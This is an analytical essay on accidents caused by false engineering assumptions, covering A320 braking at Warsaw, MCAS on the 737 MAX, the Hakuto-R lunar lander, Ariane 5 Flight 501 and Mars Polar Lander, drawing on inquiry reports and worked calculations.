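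The pilots' manual said that the spoilers extend "at MLG touch down", meaning when the main landing gear touches the runway, but the computer could respond only to its sensors. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, recommends giving a fact and its sensor value different names, such as "touch-down" and "sensed-touch-down". If the manual had used "sensed-touch-down", a pilot would at least have had a reason to ask when the sensed value might differ from the fact.

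### Why the devices were locked

With unrestricted control of the spoilers and reversers, the pilots could have deployed them as soon as the aircraft first touched the runway. But reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft. American rules had required some protection against accidental deployment since the 1950s, and an accident two years before Warsaw had shown how serious the danger was.

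On 26 May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 was climbing out of Bangkok when its left thrust reverser deployed without a command from the crew. The aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people aboard. According to *Boeing 767-300ER*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, air from the reverser disrupted the flow over the left wing. In simulations, that wing lost 25% of its lift. Wind tunnel results indicated that the crew could have recovered only by applying full controls within four to six seconds.

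Manufacturers and regulators had assumed that pilots could control an aircraft after a thrust reversal at high speed, and experience seemed to support this. The FAA's *Criteria for Assessing Transport Turbojet Fleet Thrust Reverser System Safety* (1994) counts about 200 reversals in flight and only four accidents believed to be related to them. But on older aircraft the engines hung well below the wing or were mounted at the tail, so the redirected air mostly missed the wing. On the 767 the engines were almost in front of the wing's leading edge, and at high speed and high power the redirected air went over the top of the wing.

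Boeing had tested a reversal in flight on the 767, but with the engine idling, at 220 knots and 12,000 feet. The company and the FAA considered low speed the dangerous case. An assumption that was true of older designs had become false, and the tests missed this because Boeing ran them under conditions where the assumption still held.

The designers of the A320's logic therefore had to weigh the risk of a device deploying in the air against the risk of it staying locked on the runway. Stricter conditions reduce the first risk and increase the second. Leyman notes that the later A330 and A340 needed only one main leg and the nose leg on the ground. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, since the crew had no way to release the spoilers and reversers themselves. An override would replace the assumption about shock absorbers with an assumption that pilots can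 correctly judge when they have landed.

### The dispute over cause

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. It criticised the crew for continuing to land despite the tailwind, high speed and late touchdown, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes, and that the manual gave too little information about how much extra runway a fast landing needs.

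Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reanalysed the report with a method that treats one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. They concluded that the official statement of causes left out the embankment at the end of the runway and the condition of the runway surface, both of which the report describes. They argue that the overrun might have hurt nobody if there had been open ground instead of the embankment. Their criticism applies to the statement of causes more than to the report as a whole, which lists the embankment among its findings and recommends that the Polish authorities publish its position to pilots, but not that they move it.

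Leyman calculated how far from the start of the runway the aircraft would have stopped if a single thing had been different.

| Single change | Stopping point (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 |
| Tailwind at the 10-knot limit | 2,955 |
| No aquaplaning | 2,910 |
| No delay to spoilers and brakes | 2,745 |
| Speed at 50 feet only 20 knots above normal | 2,700 |

The runway was 2,800 m long, so either of the last two changes would have stopped the aircraft before the end, with little room to spare. Leyman's discussion gives a lower figure of 2,510 m for different braking logic, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. The table's entry for aquaplaning understates its effect, because tyres that gripped would have spun up and released the spoilers sooner. Allowing for this, Leyman estimates that the aircraft would have stopped at around 2,350 m without aquaplaning. He concludes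 that the crew's decisions, the aircraft's design and the conditions at the airport were all causes, and that singling one out is of little use.

That seems right, but it does not excuse the assumption. The table shows that either a correct inference about the ground or a slower approach would probably have prevented the accident. By Leyman's calculation, the logic worked on landings up to 23 knots faster than normal. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots for windshear, which left a margin of 8, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left only 3 for gusts and errors. Whether the braking logic worked therefore depended on how fast an airline let its pilots fly, which the programmers could not control.

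### A cliff that looked like a broken sensor

On 26 April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned, but its software estimated its altitude as zero when it was about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then apparently fell to the surface.

ispace (2023) traced the error to the moment when the lander flew over the rim of a crater. The ground dropped by about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose sharply and no longer matched the software's own estimate. The software had a filter that rejected any measurement too far from the estimate, to protect the landing against a faulty sensor. It classed the reading as a fault and excluded the sensor's altitude data from then on. The space writer Jatan Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that the laser rangefinder's reading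 was correct.

The filter relied on the assumption that a large gap between measurement and estimate means the sensor has failed. This is reasonable over fairly level ground but false at a cliff, and no program could distinguish a cliff from a broken sensor by the size of the gap alone. The software would have needed other information, such as a map of the terrain along the route, or a rule for trusting the sensor again if its readings stayed consistent. By ispace's description, the filter did what its designers had built it to do, although the company wrote that the software "did not perform as expected".

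The assumption probably suited the mission better when the engineers first adopted it. ispace changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and called the change a major contributing factor in the crash. According to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*, the team had decided that Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles wide, would be more interesting. ispace ran numerous landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain on the way to the new site. A simulation can reveal a false assumption only if it includes the conditions in which the assumption fails, and these simulations did not include the cliff in a way that exposed the problem.

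As at Warsaw, the rule that failed was one the engineers had added to prevent a different accident. This landing would have been safe without the filter, but later landings would have been exposed to a faulty altimeter.

### Pilots as a safeguard

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two aircraft. Both were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. The left sensor read about 20° higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and 59° higher on the Ethiopian one, and on both flights MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

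Boeing had considered that MCAS might operate when it should not, and it relied on the pilots to deal with this. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, act immediately to counter it, and follow a memorised procedure that includes two switches for cutting off the motor. On this basis Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The classification determined which safety requirements the equipment, procedures and training had to meet.

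Boeing checked the assumptions with pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, as MCAS would, and the pilots could feel the controls grow heavy and see the trim wheel turn. But the engineers did not simulate a false sensor reading. In the real flights, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The airline crews therefore had several problems to recognise at once, instead of the single one given to the simulator pilots, and no clear indication of which to deal with first.

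Boeing relied on pilots to protect against a false activation of MCAS, but a false sensor reading, one possible cause of such an activation, also made the pilots less likely to respond as Boeing expected. Engineers who treated a sensor failure and a slow response as independent would have underestimated the chance of both happening together.

The three crews responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same fault, the crew used the cutoff switches after several nose-down movements, turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, and cut the motor off again. They landed safely. The crew on the Lion Air accident flight used the switches on the control wheel to counter more than 20 movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew used the cutoff switches while the aircraft was still badly out of trim. They appear from the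 recorded data to have turned the motor back on by about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

Someone at Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. CBS News reported that the company allowed pilots about four seconds to respond, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Six internal reports recorded this over several years, yet Boeing never told the FAA or its customers.

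FAA guidance also allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve abnormal control forces, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* notes that the four-second figure followed accepted standards. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treated the two crashes of a "compliant" aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed. The MAX is a less clear-cut example than Warsaw, because the committee also concluded that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. Aviation Week nevertheless describes the software as functioning as designed in both crashes, since it pushed the nose down in response to a high reading. Even if MCAS had met every design requirement, Boeing would still have been relying on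 a pilot response that it had tested only without the accompanying alerts.

The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers of all large passenger aircraft certified in the United States, not just the MAX, to reconsider any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Manufacturers were to take into account all the alerts that might sound at once. The recommendations went beyond the MAX because Boeing used the same assumptions on all its models and the FAA's guidance also applied to other manufacturers.

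## Ariane 5: reused software and a different trajectory

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana, using guidance software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. About half a minute after lift-off it veered off course and broke up, with four scientific satellites on board. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 370 million dollars and a year's delay to the programme.

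The European and French space agencies appointed an independent Inquiry Board, which published *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) within seven weeks of the failure. Searchers had recovered both inertial reference units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad. Investigators read the units' memories and reproduced the failure in simulations using the recorded trajectory, so there is little doubt about the sequence of events. But engineers argued for years about what kind of mistake had caused the failure.

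### The last seconds of Flight 501

Ariane 5's main computer steered the rocket by swiveling the nozzles of the two boosters and the main engine. It relied on data about the rocket's orientation and movement from an inertial reference unit, a box containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer could switch to if the active unit failed.

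The units' software included an alignment function, which worked out which directions were down and north while the rocket stood on the launch pad. This function also calculated the horizontal bias, a number that indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. The software calculated the bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can represent very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

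On Flight 501 the alignment function was still running after lift-off. As the rocket gained horizontal speed, the horizontal bias became too large to convert. The processor raised an exception, a signal that an operation has gone wrong. That part of the program had no instructions for handling one, so the unit followed its general rule for exceptions and shut down. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped in the next 72-millisecond data cycle.

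| Seconds from the command to ignite the main engine | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The inertial units enter flight mode, and alignment continues for another 50 seconds |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit stops |
| About 36.75 | The active unit stops |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | Alignment would have ended |

As it shut down, the active unit sent a diagnostic pattern meant to help engineers locate the fault. The main computer treated this pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. Aerodynamic forces then pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

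The main computer's mistake hastened the break-up, but the Board considered the mission lost once both units had stopped, because the rocket then had no guidance information. Le Lann counts the mix-up between error messages and flight data as a separate fault that could destroy a later rocket, although correcting it would not have saved this one.

### Why alignment was still running

The alignment function kept running during the flight because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and five seconds before ignition the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two points, they would normally have had to repeat the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more, and might have missed a short launch window. Engineers therefore let alignment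 continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to regain full control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.

When the countdown went ahead normally, alignment continued for about 40 seconds of flight. Its results were meaningless after liftoff, because the calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still and treats any real movement as sensor error. This did no harm on Ariane 4, whose guidance did not need the results.

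Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The Board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board, later gave an account that complicates the usual description of the accident as a case of reused software. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) reports his explanation that the original Ariane 4 unit had mechanical gyroscopes and a program in assembly language. Engineers then rewrote the software in Ada for a new unit with laser gyroscopes. They kept the calculation that later overflowed, although it probably made sense only for mechanical gyroscopes. Ladkin concludes that the engineers reused old requirements but no software.

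That conclusion seems too strong. The Board found that the Ariane 5 unit was practically the same as one then flying on Ariane 4, particularly in its software. The two accounts are compatible if the rewritten unit flew on Ariane 4 before Ariane 5. In that case, engineers carried an unnecessary calculation forward twice, first to a new kind of gyroscope and then to a new rocket.

### A value that stayed in range on Ariane 4

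The requirement, R, was that the main computer receive correct guidance data throughout the flight. The specification, S, defined how the unit should calculate and send the data, and required it to shut down after any exception. One of the domain assumptions, W, was that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits while alignment was running.

This was true on Ariane 4 because the rocket did not gain enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds of flight for the bias to reach the limit. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. If the bias grew in proportion to velocity, an invented value of 10,000 on Ariane 4 would become 50,000 at the same point on Ariane 5, well above the limit of 32,767.

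Reusing software in this way keeps S and the program but changes W, so engineers who had shown that the unit met its requirement on Ariane 4 would have had to repeat the satisfaction argument with facts about Ariane 5. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4's trajectory, but they provided no evidence about a horizontal bias above 32,767, because no Ariane 4 flight had produced one.

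The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They had examined every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because each check takes processor time and they wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity.

A French article, *bogues de logiciel et bogues de management 737 max et autres catastrophes*, reproduces the code that protects a similar variable, the vertical bias. The code replaces any value above 32,767 with the largest number that fits, and any value below −32,768 with the smallest. The same code for the horizontal bias would have stored a wrong number on Flight 501, but the unit would presumably have kept running, and nothing in the flight depended on that number.

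The engineers left three variables unprotected because they reasoned that the values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. The Board also found that the engineers had not fully understood what values the variable could take after lift-off. If they had based their reasoning on Ariane 4's trajectory and written this down, anyone moving the unit to another rocket would have known what to recalculate.

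Several companies had agreed to leave the variables unprotected. The source code contained no justification, and the Board thought that the volume of project documents had hidden the decision from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. The companies had also agreed, for reasons the Board does not give, to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's requirements and specification. Without these data, the supplier's engineers could not have worked out from their specification that the bias would overflow.

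### Two units with the same fault

The overflow occurred in an unneeded calculation and would have done little harm if the unit had kept running. But the unit's specification required it to report any exception, store the details in memory and stop its processor. The unit could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's attitude after a shutdown was too difficult.

The Board traced this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. If a chip fails in one unit, it makes sense to shut that unit down and use the other. The rule therefore relied on a second domain assumption, that an exception means a random hardware fault in one unit, which the backup is unlikely to share.

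If each unit has a one in a thousand chance of a random hardware failure during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. This calculation does not apply to a design fault, because two units that run the same program and sense the same motion will make the same error. If one shuts down, the other will too. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Leveson points out in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that both computers shut themselves down exactly as their designers had intended, while processing the same unexpected value. The Board described the result as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

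Adding more identical backups would not have helped. Le Lann argues that any number of them will fail together whenever the system's design contains a mistake. In his view, engineers who rely on identical units must prove that the design has no such mistake, and otherwise they should use units that differ from one another.

Different units are only a partial solution, however. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, notes that people working independently can still make the same errors. A second team writing its own Ariane 5 program from the same specification, with no trajectory data, might well have chosen a 16-bit integer too, and so repeated the false assumption.

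The Board preferred that a unit keep sending its best estimate after a software error. It also objected to the programme's view that software should be considered correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended the opposite view. The supplier was "only following the specification given to it" when it made the processor stop, so a tester who caused an overflow and saw the unit shut down would have had to record a pass.

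### The test that nobody ran

Engineers could have tested the unit realistically on the ground. A test bench cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration in all three directions, but they could have put the unit on a turntable to simulate the rocket's rotation and replaced the accelerometers' output with artificial signals calculated from the predicted flight. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault.

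The supplier rigorously tested the unit's resistance to environmental conditions, even beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. It did not test the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, mainly because the specification did not contain the trajectory. Because of this omission, the supplier could not calculate the overflow on paper and had no instruction to run the test that would have produced it.

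A second opportunity came when engineers simulated complete flights to check the rocket's whole control system. They originally planned to include the real inertial units, with artificial signals in place of the gyroscopes and accelerometers. In 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead, for four reasons:

- They regarded the units as fully qualified by the earlier equipment tests.
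- The electronics that generated the artificial signals were not precise enough to test the navigation software properly.
- They could simulate failures of a unit only with a model.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made the connection more complicated and perhaps less precise.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it clearly better to test the real units as part of the system, even with some loss of accuracy. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the agencies' public statement on the findings, adds that the simulations did not take the alignment function into account. They therefore could not reveal the overflow, because they left out the calculation that caused it.

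The first of the four reasons was the weakest. The simulation team relied on equipment tests to show the units were suitable for Ariane 5, but the testers had worked from a specification that did not describe how Ariane 5 would fly.

### A declaration of operating limits

The unit's specification also did not state the limits imposed by its own design. A designer had chosen to represent the horizontal bias in 16 bits, though nobody had asked for that format, so the unit was safe only on trajectories that kept the bias in range. The Board wanted it to be mandatory to declare such limits for every mission-critical device. It thought that declaring them for this unit would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

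The declaration might have stated that the horizontal bias must stay between −32,768 and 32,767 while alignment runs, and given the corresponding limit on horizontal velocity. The velocity limit would have been more useful, because an engineer who plans trajectories knows the rocket's velocity but has probably never heard of horizontal bias.

Gunter and colleagues make the buyer responsible for facts about the world, but the buyer of an inertial unit cannot check an assumption that comes from the unit's internal design unless the seller discloses it. The seller can do this by declaring the unit's limits. The buyer must then compare those limits with the planned flight, which is why the Board also recommended that specifications and test requirements include trajectory data.

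Such a declaration will probably be incomplete, because designers can list only the limits they have noticed. The engineers could have included the horizontal bias, though, because they had already identified it as one of seven variables at risk.

de Dalmau and Gigou, in *Ariane-5*, describe what the programme changed before the next flight. Engineers switched alignment off after lift-off, altered the handling of exceptions so that they would not stop the processor, and prepared to run simulations with a real processor from the inertial unit. They also planned to register the flight limitations of all the software on board. Previously the programme had treated a device and its software as a single item, so people working on the rest of the rocket knew too little about what the software did. The programme now made its main contractor responsible for understanding how each device's software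 behaved in the whole rocket.

### The argument over the cause

The Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software". Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer, who promoted a programming method called Design by Contract, offered a narrower diagnosis. In this method, programmers attach conditions to each piece of code, including a precondition that must be true before anyone uses it. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the accident a "reuse specification error". They thought the engineers had been entitled to leave out a check for something that could not happen on Ariane 4. Their mistake was to reuse the code on Ariane 5 when nothing in it stated the condition on which it depended. Jézéquel and Meyer proposed this precondition for the conversion:

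horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

In "Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane," Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that stating the reused code's precondition explicitly would probably have prevented the crash. A test might have revealed a violation, but they relied mainly on reviewers, who would have checked that every use of the code satisfied the precondition. They did not expect the rocket to check it in flight, because processor time was limited. Under the existing rules, an in-flight check would not have saved Flight 501, since a violated precondition raises an exception and any exception shut down the inertial reference unit.

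Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, found mistakes in the proposed line. It applies to a number that is already an integer, but the failure occurred during the conversion from floating point to integer. It also sets no lower limit, although a large negative value would overflow too. These errors are easy to correct, but they show that a programmer can write an assumption down incorrectly even after the accident has revealed it.

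Garlington's objection about the reviewers is more serious. They needed Ariane 5's trajectory to decide whether the bias would stay below the maximum, but the partners had left it out of the specification. The supplier's staff might also have lacked the expertise to analyse the whole rocket. Reviewers from the main contractor might have had the data and the expertise, but their company had taken part in the decision to omit the data, so they might not have questioned it. Garlington thought that a test of the integrated system would have found the fault without any changes to the code or added preconditions.

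In a reply on a web page, Jézéquel agreed that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, and said that engineers must check a component's specification before they use it in a new setting. Robert Dewar, an advocate of the Ada language whose comments appear on the same page, thought it was a good idea to state what a component requires of its users. But he was unconvinced by the claim that a particular language would have saved the rocket, because almost any extra care at this point would have saved it.

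After these concessions, the two sides disagree mainly about where people should write an assumption and who is likely to read it. Garlington's argument seems stronger for this accident. Reviewers who had the precondition but no trajectory data could not have known that Ariane 5's flight would violate it. If the specification had included the trajectory, the supplier would have had reason to test the unit on it, and the test would have revealed the overflow even without a written precondition.

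Le Lann places the fault further from the programmers, with the systems engineers who design the rocket as a whole. Horizontal velocity depends on how the rocket flies, so in his view they should have told the programmers what range to allow for. If the same conversion had been built into a chip with the same 16-bit limit, he argues, the flight would have failed in the same way and the Board would have blamed a hardware error. He adds that the flight would also have failed if engineers had proved every component correct against its specification.

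This explains the supplier's position well, but it understates the programmers' responsibility a little. They could have asked for the trajectory, and the list of seven variables gave them a reason to.

*The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, a later article by Le Lann, attributes the accident to a single cause: nobody had specified that alignment must stop after lift-off. Only someone who knew Ariane 5's design could have specified this. The software therefore suited an imaginary rocket, "Ariane 4.5", which used Ariane 5's technology but still needed alignment in flight. Because engineers switched alignment off after lift-off on the next two flights, Le Lann argues that correcting the errors in the alignment code no longer had any practical relevance.

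*The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview on the website of Ladkin's research group, calls this argument compelling. The argument identifies the simplest change that would have saved the flight, but as a full explanation it omits the rule that shut down both units. Even with alignment switched off, another unexpected exception in the shared software could have stopped both units under that rule. Le Lann's original paper gave a fuller explanation because it also blamed the reliance on identical backups.

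Ladkin (1998) tried to classify the Ariane 5 error by elimination. Everyone agreed that the hardware was sound, so the mistake had to be in the requirements or in the design, which for him includes the code. In his view, Jézéquel and Meyer had ruled out a design error and so should have concluded that it was a requirements error, but they recommended a change to the way programmers write code, which is a design remedy. He did agree with them that stating the range of a variable is part of good practice. He thought the programming language should force programmers to state explicitly when they leave an exception unhandled, so that safety inspectors could find the statement, though he conceded that they might still overlook it.

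Some of this dispute comes from the word "requirement". The designers of Ariane 5 chose its trajectory, but for the supplier of the inertial unit it was a fact about the world that the unit's software had to cope with and could not change. Omitting the trajectory is therefore both a missing requirement from the supplier's customer and a missing domain assumption in the supplier's reasoning.

Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collected five explanations for the failure, which were faults in the programming, design, requirements analysis, testing and project management. He accepted all five, and remarked that they came from researchers, since practitioners were much less keen to take the blame. His own explanation was that two requirements had conflicted, because the unit was supposed to withstand errors and also keep its processor load under 80%. The engineers left three variables unprotected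 to stay under the load limit. Nuseibeh considers this decision correct at the time, but it was wrong for the new rocket and nobody reviewed it.

His account explains, as the others mostly do not, how competent people could make a defensible decision and still lose the rocket years later. It also suggests a practical remedy, which is to review old decisions about risk whenever the requirements change. A large project cannot reopen every past decision after each change, so engineers have to know which decisions the change affects. For the horizontal bias, they had to know that the decision to leave it unprotected depended on the trajectory, and they could not have learned this from the source code.

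## Mars Polar Lander: a known sensor signal missing from the specification

Nobody compared Ariane 5's horizontal bias with its trajectory before it flew, but the engineers behind NASA's Mars Polar Lander had recorded the signal that probably caused its loss. They saw it in a test two and a half years before the landing. The project also had a requirement that should have made the signal harmless, but neither the test result nor the requirement reached the document the programmers worked from.

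Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the lander, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project for NASA. The lander was meant to spend 90 days studying climate and water near Mars's south pole. On 3 December 1999 it turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no data during the descent, so investigators could establish only a probable cause of the loss.

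JPL appointed a Special Review Board under John Casani. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the software had most probably shut down the engines 40 m above the ground. A separate team under Thomas Young, who had held a senior post at Lockheed Martin, reached the same conclusion in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000).

### Detecting the ground

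The lander was to descend on a parachute, drop away from it a little over a kilometre up, and land using twelve small engines. Each of its three legs had a magnet and a Hall effect sensor, a chip that responds to magnetic fields. When a foot touched the ground, the magnet and chip would shift relative to each other, weakening the field at the chip and causing the sensor to signal touchdown.

The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they could tip the lander over. It therefore acted on the first leg to signal, with the other legs as backups. Stopping the engines too early would be just as bad, because the lander would fall.

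Requirement R was that the engines stop within 50 ms after touchdown, and not before it. The software could not observe the ground, so it relied on the domain assumption that two consecutive touchdown readings from one sensor mean the leg is on the ground.

This assumption was false while the legs were opening. Springs unfolded them into the landing position while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt could cause a sensor to signal touchdown for a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds.

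The JPL Special Review Board put the opening of the legs at an altitude of about 1,500 m, but the NASA team under Young put it at 4.8 km. The higher figure fits the team's timeline better. In that timeline, the legs opened 40 seconds before the parachute was released, when the lander was still moving at 79 m/s, so it would have fallen roughly 3 km in between. The difference does not affect the explanation, which requires only that the legs opened well before the lander reached 40 m.

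### A flag that nothing cleared

The Board's flow chart of the touchdown software has six variables:

- *Touchdown Monitor* records whether monitoring has started.
- *Current Touchdown Indicator* is the sensor's latest reading, True for touchdown and False otherwise.
- *Last Touchdown Indicator* is the reading from 10 ms earlier.
- *Indicator State* is a flag that becomes True when two consecutive readings are True.
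- *Indicator Health* is Good or Failed.
- *Event Enabled* determines whether the software may shut down the engines.

One routine set the starting values about 12 minutes before the lander was due to reach 40 m. The main routine then ran 100 times a second. For each leg, it moved the current reading into *Last*, took a new reading, and set *Indicator State* to True if both readings were True. Otherwise, it left *Indicator State* unchanged. Finally, it shut down the engines if *Indicator State* was True, *Indicator Health* was Good and *Event Enabled* was Enabled.

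A third routine ran once, when the radar detected an altitude of 40 m. It marked a sensor as Failed if its last two readings were both True. It then set *Event Enabled* to Enabled.

For a leg whose sensor gave a false signal lasting 25 ms, the variables would have changed as follows. *Touchdown Monitor* was Started throughout.

| Moment | Last, Current | Indicator State | Indicator Health | Event Enabled |
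|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring starts | False, False | False | Good | Disabled |
| The leg springs open | True, True | True | Good | Disabled |
| The leg settles | False, False | True | Good | Disabled |
| The lander reaches 40 m | False, False | True | Good | Enabled |
| The main routine runs again | False, False | True | Good | Engines shut down |

By the Board's timings, about a minute passed between the second row and the last. In that time the sensor correctly read "no touchdown" about 6,000 times, but the program had no instruction to set *Indicator State* back to False.

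The error is easy to miss, even in a short program. In *Error Checking*, a column in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, an engineer rewrote the flow chart as about twenty lines of code and invited readers to find the mistake. Although he already knew the Board's answer, he needed a long session with pencil and paper to confirm it.

Engineers on the next lander, planned for 2001, corrected the program by adding one line just before the comparison of the two readings:

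IndicatorState = FALSE

The main routine now clears the flag every 10 ms and sets it again only if the two latest readings are both True. The flag is therefore cleared within 10 ms after a false signal from an opening leg ends. The corrected program still relies on the assumption that two True readings in a row mean the lander has touched down, but only during the last 40 m, long after the legs have settled.

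At 40 m the lander was descending at about 13 m/s. The Board's report gives two figures for the speed at which it would then have hit the ground, about 20 m/s and 22 m/s. Gravity on Mars is 3.7 m/s², so a free fall from 40 m gives √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), a little under 22 m/s. The planned landing speed was 2.4 m/s.

### The check that passed the sensor

The routine that ran at 40 m checked for sensors that were stuck on, rejecting any that was signalling touchdown at that moment. The sensor on the jolted leg had been reading correctly for about a minute, so it passed. The false signal was still recorded only in *Indicator State*, which the routine did not examine.

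If the false signal had continued until the lander reached 40 m, the software would have ignored that sensor and relied on the other two. The lander was therefore safer with a sensor that had failed completely than with a working one that gave one brief false signal.

Engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck on, but never with a signal that came and went. In the test, the program correctly rejected the stuck sensor and stopped the engines when another leg signalled a real touchdown. The Board thought this result had given the engineers some confidence in the software.

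### How long a false signal had to last

Whether an opening leg set the flag depended on how long its signal lasted and when the software took its readings. Tests on a development model and on the lander's own legs gave average durations from 5 to 33 ms.

Since readings were 10 ms apart, a signal shorter than 10 ms could never cover two of them, and one of 20 ms or more always did. For a duration d between 10 and 20 ms, suppose that the first reading comes u milliseconds after the signal begins, where u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. The second reading comes at u + 10, and it still catches the signal if u is at most d − 10. The chance of two touchdown readings is therefore

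(d − 10) / 10.

A 12 ms signal sets the flag 20% of the time, and a 16 ms signal 60% of the time.

After the loss, engineers suspected that the development model had been tested too many times to represent the lost lander, whose legs had opened only twice before the flight. To get measurements from legs in a similar condition, they put the 2001 lander in a vacuum chamber, at temperatures like those it would meet on Mars, and opened all three legs twice. The table gives the length of each signal and its chance of setting the flag.

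| | Leg at 0° | Leg at 120° | Leg at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 12 ms (20%) | 26.5 ms (100%) | 7.3 ms (0%) |
| Second test | 16 ms (60%) | 12 ms (20%) | 25 ms (100%) |

A signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines, so either set of signals would have destroyed the lander. The Board also listed the leg with the 16 ms signal among those that would have caused a shutdown. By this calculation, a shutdown from that leg was likely but not certain, but the leg with the 25 ms signal would have caused one anyway.

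By the same arithmetic, even a well-run test could have missed the error. If all three signals had lasted 12 ms, and the timing of the readings was independent from leg to leg, the chance that at least one leg set its flag would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A team that opened the legs once and watched for an engine shutdown would have seen nothing wrong about half the time. Measuring how long the signals lasted would have been more informative, because any signal longer than 10 ms could set a flag.

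The designers also could not easily have solved the problem by requiring more consecutive readings. A 33 ms signal can cover four readings, so they would have needed five. After a real touchdown, the fifth reading could come as late as 50 ms after contact, which would use up all the time allowed for stopping the engines. The false signals were too similar in length to the shortest real signal the software had to act on, so the software had to distinguish them by when they occurred.

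### The clause that disappeared

The project's system requirements did distinguish them in this way. Lockheed Martin's engineers wrote these requirements for the whole lander, then derived a software requirements specification from them. The Board compared the two documents, which are paraphrased here.

| System requirements | Software specification |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry so that the processor's load stays constant | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
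| Do not begin to use the data until 12 m above the surface (later changed to 40 m) | Nothing corresponding |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that appears to have failed | On enabling touchdown detection, mark a sensor as bad if it signals touchdown on two consecutive readings |
| Base the decision on two consecutive touchdown readings from one sensor | Generate the landing event on two consecutive touchdown readings from any good sensor |

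The software specification also required the program to be able to check for touchdown whether or not it was yet allowed to generate the landing event. This requirement is close to the missing clause, but it permits early checking without forbidding the program from storing the result.

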